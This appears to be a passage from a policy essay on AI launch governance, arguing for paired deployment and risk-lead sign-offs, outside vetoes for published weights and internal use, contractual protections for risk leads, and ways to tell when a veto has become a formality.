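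The airline comparison fails most seriously when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then copy the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Heron's filter and account suspensions would be useless because they run on the company's own computers. Publishing weights should therefore require a separate release that doesn't count safeguards users can remove. Testers should first retrain the model to misbehave and see what it can do. Amending or withdrawing the release can't undo a mistake, so this is the strongest case for adding a third veto from outside the company.

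Internal use has the opposite problem, because it may have no launch. Staff often use a model for research long before customers see it, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use. But a model can do damage before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

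For internal use, both people should sign before a model first gets network access, company passwords or the ability to act unsupervised, even in a test. The head of research computing could sign instead of the deployment lead. The release should state the purpose and permissions and expire after perhaps 30 days. Researchers could work within those limits without further approval, since requiring both signatures for every experiment would soon make them meaningless.

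### The case for one executive

The simplest alternative is to let one executive decide and give everyone else the right to escalate. An article in The Jerusalem Post argues that the person who accepts a risk must be able to build and run the controls that manage it. Otherwise, it warns, the decision ends up with whoever is closest to the deadline. With one decision-maker, nobody can use a second signature to avoid responsibility or assume that someone else did the checking. An executive can also weigh a model's benefits, while a risk lead may get all the blame for an accident and no credit for a useful launch.

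These arguments are good, and probably decisive for minor updates and low-risk products. But for a model like Heron, the executive who owns the launch is also under the most pressure to go ahead. An escalation right helps only if someone more senior is willing to stop a launch the executive wants, perhaps the night before and after hearing mostly the executive's side.

Companies can also put an executive in charge of the decision without creating a way to escalate disagreements. Amazon's framework has senior leaders review the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework only 10 percent for designating people to advise and challenge management, because the framework lists reviewers without clearly giving anyone that role.

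A company can add a second veto without blurring responsibility. The deployment lead can be the named person accountable for the launch and still need the risk lead's signature.

### The case for an outside signer

Others would say the risk lead is too weak, because an employee can't be independent of the employer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor inside each major AI company who can stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a set capability level. All the companies would pay into a common fund for these supervisors, so that none could withdraw its own supervisor's funding. They judge independence by who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. The risk lead does rather badly on this test, even with the board committee's protection.

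A government could also hold the second veto. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which imagines a single national project to build very powerful AI, proposes an outside board with legal authority over training and deployment, including internal use. It would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible, so that the board didn't also gain control over what the AI is for. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), among the bills now before Congress, the MONITOR Act would give a regulator such a veto, and the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use too.

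But an outsider may know too little. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that a developer may see jumps in capability or signs of misuse that its business customers couldn't reliably observe in time. A government evaluator working in the company's offices could observe more than a customer, but would still depend on the company's staff to explain what the tests mean. Outsiders can also be timid. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed. And a government could refuse a release for political reasons, so Amodei wants to limit this power to four specific risks and add safeguards against favoritism.

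An outside signer therefore works better alongside the risk lead than as a replacement. The extra veto would delay some safe models, so it makes most sense for published weights and for models with the most dangerous capabilities. A company could start with its own two signers without waiting for Congress. The September accord leaves room for a later law by stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

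### What protects the risk lead

A federal statute protects pilots and dispatchers who report safety violations, but AI safety staff have no equivalent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law. Employees of listed companies have some protection if they report fraud against shareholders. That could help a risk lead whose company tells investors that a filter works when it doesn't, but not one who only thinks the filter is too weak.

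California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes further. It forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over them. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the Act covers and weakened its safeguards.

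Heron's risk lead would probably count as a covered employee, because their job is to assess such risks. But the wording of the refusal would matter, as it does for an airline captain. "Attackers could use this to shut down hospital networks across the country" might qualify, while "The answers feel slightly off" almost certainly wouldn't, although it could be just as good a reason to wait.

A draft bill from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would add whistleblower protections, but it isn't law.

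Even a good statute is hard to apply when a firing may have had mixed motives. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues thinking of objecting to the next launch can tell who is right. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that later firings at OpenAI also show the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so this is an advocate's view, but a company could answer it by letting someone independent review such dismissals.

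The money at stake is also much larger than an airline captain's two weeks' pay. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, which backed down after press coverage. A risk lead who holds $2 million in shares and sees a one-in-ten chance of losing them for refusing to approve a deployment faces an expected loss of $200,000.

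The risk lead's contract should therefore provide the protections that the law doesn't. The company shouldn't be able to cancel the risk lead's shares after a refusal, or fire the risk lead without the board committee's agreement. An arbitrator should hear any dispute within a couple of months, and the company should keep paying the risk lead until then. No agreement should stop the risk lead from telling regulators about a danger. Any deputy needs the same terms, or the company will prefer to deal with the deputy.

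### When the veto has become a formality

A lack of refusals is a warning sign, but only over a long period. If one draft release in 20 deserves a refusal and the company writes ten a year, even perfect signers would have a 36 percent chance of refusing nothing in two years. Changes to a draft's conditions are more informative. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A company should worry if all its drafts over two years went out exactly as written.

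The timing of documents is easier to check. If the signers regularly get the complete evidence the evening before an announced launch, they don't have time to judge it properly before they approve. The company can record when the last test result arrived and when each person signed. It should also look at what each of them read. Two signers who worked from the same ten-page summary have not reviewed the evidence independently, and identical comments on their forms would suggest that one copied the other.

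Nobody can override a refusal under this design, so people will tend to work around it. They may call a launch a preview, a pilot or a minor update, or use an emergency exception meant for urgent security fixes. Several unexplained exceptions are worse than one open argument with the risk lead, so whoever allows an exception should record their name and reason, and the board committee should read the whole list every few months.

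Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop as unproven until someone has used or tested it. A company can test it with little effort by having the risk lead refuse a routine release once a year, without warning the launch team. The board committee could then watch whether the system keeps the model locked and who calls to complain.
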